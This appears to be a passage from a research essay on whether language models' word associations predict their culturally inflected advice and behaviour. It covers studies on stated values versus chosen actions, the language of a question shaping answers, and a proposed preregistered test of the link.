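Given GPT-4o-mini's 1,144 conflicts and its score of 0.56, *D* is about 740. In another 729 cases, the model rejected the value but chose the action that expressed it. Its rejection of a value therefore predicted its choice only about half the time.

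Always predicting that GPT-4o-mini will choose the action expressing the value, regardless of its statements, is about as accurate as relying on them. The first method would be wrong in about 1,155 cases and the second in 1,144.

Some of the conflicts may arise because the actions, which a language model wrote, are sometimes unclear. In one example about work in India, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. The study counts this as an expression of social power, but it could also describe a competent manager. People with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88 per cent of them correct, so unclear actions probably don't explain most of the gap.

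The study doesn't include word associations, so it can't show whether they would predict actions better than stated values do. They might, if they are less guarded, and Bai and colleagues found bias in associations and decisions where direct questions had found little. But an association is less closely related to a choice than a statement of approval is. If a model can reject a value and then act on it, it can surely respond to "power" with "corruption" and still recommend taking charge. A fair comparison would use stated values and associations to predict the same actions.

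### How the language of a question changes the answer

In ordinary use, a model rarely chooses between two options. Jain and Chopra (2026) studied open-ended advice instead in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*. They wrote 20 questions on topics such as health, business and education, based on what people had asked a real chatbot, and removed any reference to a culture. They translated the questions from English into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers to each version from five small and medium-sized models.

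They then translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish context. For most answers, it chose the context associated with the language of the original question. A model can therefore assume an Indian setting because a question is written in Hindi, even if it doesn't mention India.

The quality of the answers also varied by language, with all five models doing best in English and consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. The judging model's difficulties with those languages didn't seem to be the cause, because English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

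The cultural classification is less secure. Translated text can keep traces of its source, such as phrasing, and the judging model might have classified the answers by those traces rather than by the substance of the advice. Jain and Chopra could check this by translating the English answers into Hindi and back before classifying them. If the judge then classified them as Indian, translation alone would explain part of the result. Their other evidence doesn't depend on a judge. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on factual questions about different cultures changed significantly with the language of the questions, but not when the researchers added different random strings of characters to them.

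An English word-association test may not predict what a model does in Hindi, so researchers need associations in the language that people will use. Even then, a model may refer to the local culture without giving advice that reflects its values. For example, if someone asks in Hindi whether to leave a family business, the model might mention Diwali sales but advise them to follow their own ambitions, which may not be what most Indians would advise. In the survey study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, naming the country did more to bring models' values closer to local ones than asking in the local language did.

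### Why associations and behaviour can come apart

Word associations probably predict a model's behavior only weakly, partly because being familiar with a culture is different from sharing its values. A model that answers the Chinese word for "green" with "hat" has probably learned the idiom about unfaithful partners, but its answer doesn't show whether it would advise a betrayed husband to forgive his wife. Association norms have the same limitation with people, but a volunteer usually belongs to one or two cultures, whereas a model is trained on text from many and can reproduce associations from any of them on request.

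Another possible cause is that training a model to give acceptable answers changes those answers but not its associations. GPT-4's results fit this explanation, since it refused to blame anyone without evidence but still paired "black" with every unpleasant word. If the explanation is right, associations would overstate bias in situations developers had prepared for and would be more useful in others. Associations also can't be used to predict refusals, since Bai and colleagues' models refused up to a fifth of the decisions but none of the association tasks.

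However, training to reduce bias may change associations more than this account assumes. In the human network that Abramski and colleagues built, "Christian" had more positive connections than "Muslim", while the reverse was true in Mistral's and Llama's networks. All three models' networks also connected some sexual-orientation groups more positively than others, although people showed almost no such difference. Abramski and colleagues suspect that training to reduce bias had overcorrected it. Testing the same model before and after that training would show whether it changes associations, behaviour or both. Associations could still predict behaviour if both changed together.

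Context can also override a link between two words. Each association behind the suggestion of wine after prayer might be normal. A model could answer "evening" with "wine", as many English speakers might, and "Maghrib" with "prayer" and "Islam". It could also answer "Islam" with "no alcohol". It would make the mistake by failing to combine these links when writing about a particular evening, and a test that presents one word at a time doesn't measure whether a model does this. A model with the same associations might get it right if the user had mentioned Ramadan a few lines earlier.

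Finally, a model's behaviour may change during use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, study models that develop new biases while making a series of decisions. An association test given beforehand could not detect these biases because they would not exist yet.

Forecasting may still be possible despite these possibilities. Psychologists still debate how well the Implicit Association Test predicts discrimination by people. Even a measure that predicts individual decisions badly can help researchers decide which behavior to examine, and Bai and colleagues recommend their own test for this purpose.

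### A study that would test the link

Researchers could begin a proper test by using the human norms to choose about a dozen topics, such as ageing parents, debt, marriage and overtime, on which American and Chinese volunteers give clearly different associations. They would give 20 models the matching cues in English and Chinese, using many wordings of the instructions. They would then score each model on each topic by how much closer its associations were to the Chinese norms than to the American ones.

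The researchers would publish their forecasts before collecting any data on the models' behaviour. In new conversations, they would ask the models for advice without naming a country or using the cue words. One message might read, "My mother keeps falling at home and I have just been offered a job in another city." American and Chinese volunteers would answer the same message, to check whether the two populations give different advice. If they did not, there would be no cultural difference for the forecasts to predict.

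Raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer would record what the answer recommended, such as taking the job or staying near the mother. They would ignore local details such as festivals and foods, so that a model couldn't score as Chinese just by setting its answer in China.

If associations predict advice, models whose associations about parents are more Chinese should more often give the advice that Chinese volunteers prefer. With 20 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Several models from one developer would provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, because they share training data and methods.

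A correlation could still arise because some models are better at Chinese, or lean towards China on every topic. The researchers could check this by comparing predictions across topics. Associations with parents should predict advice about parents better than they predict advice about debt. They should also improve the forecast after accounting for each model's skill in Chinese and its answers to survey questions on the same topic; otherwise, a survey would work as well.

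The last step would be to train some copies of a model on Chinese associations about parents and others, as a control, on the same associations with shuffled cues, then ask them all for advice again. If only the real associations moved the model's advice towards that of the Chinese volunteers, and only on questions about parents, that would suggest the associations influence the advice rather than just correlate with it.
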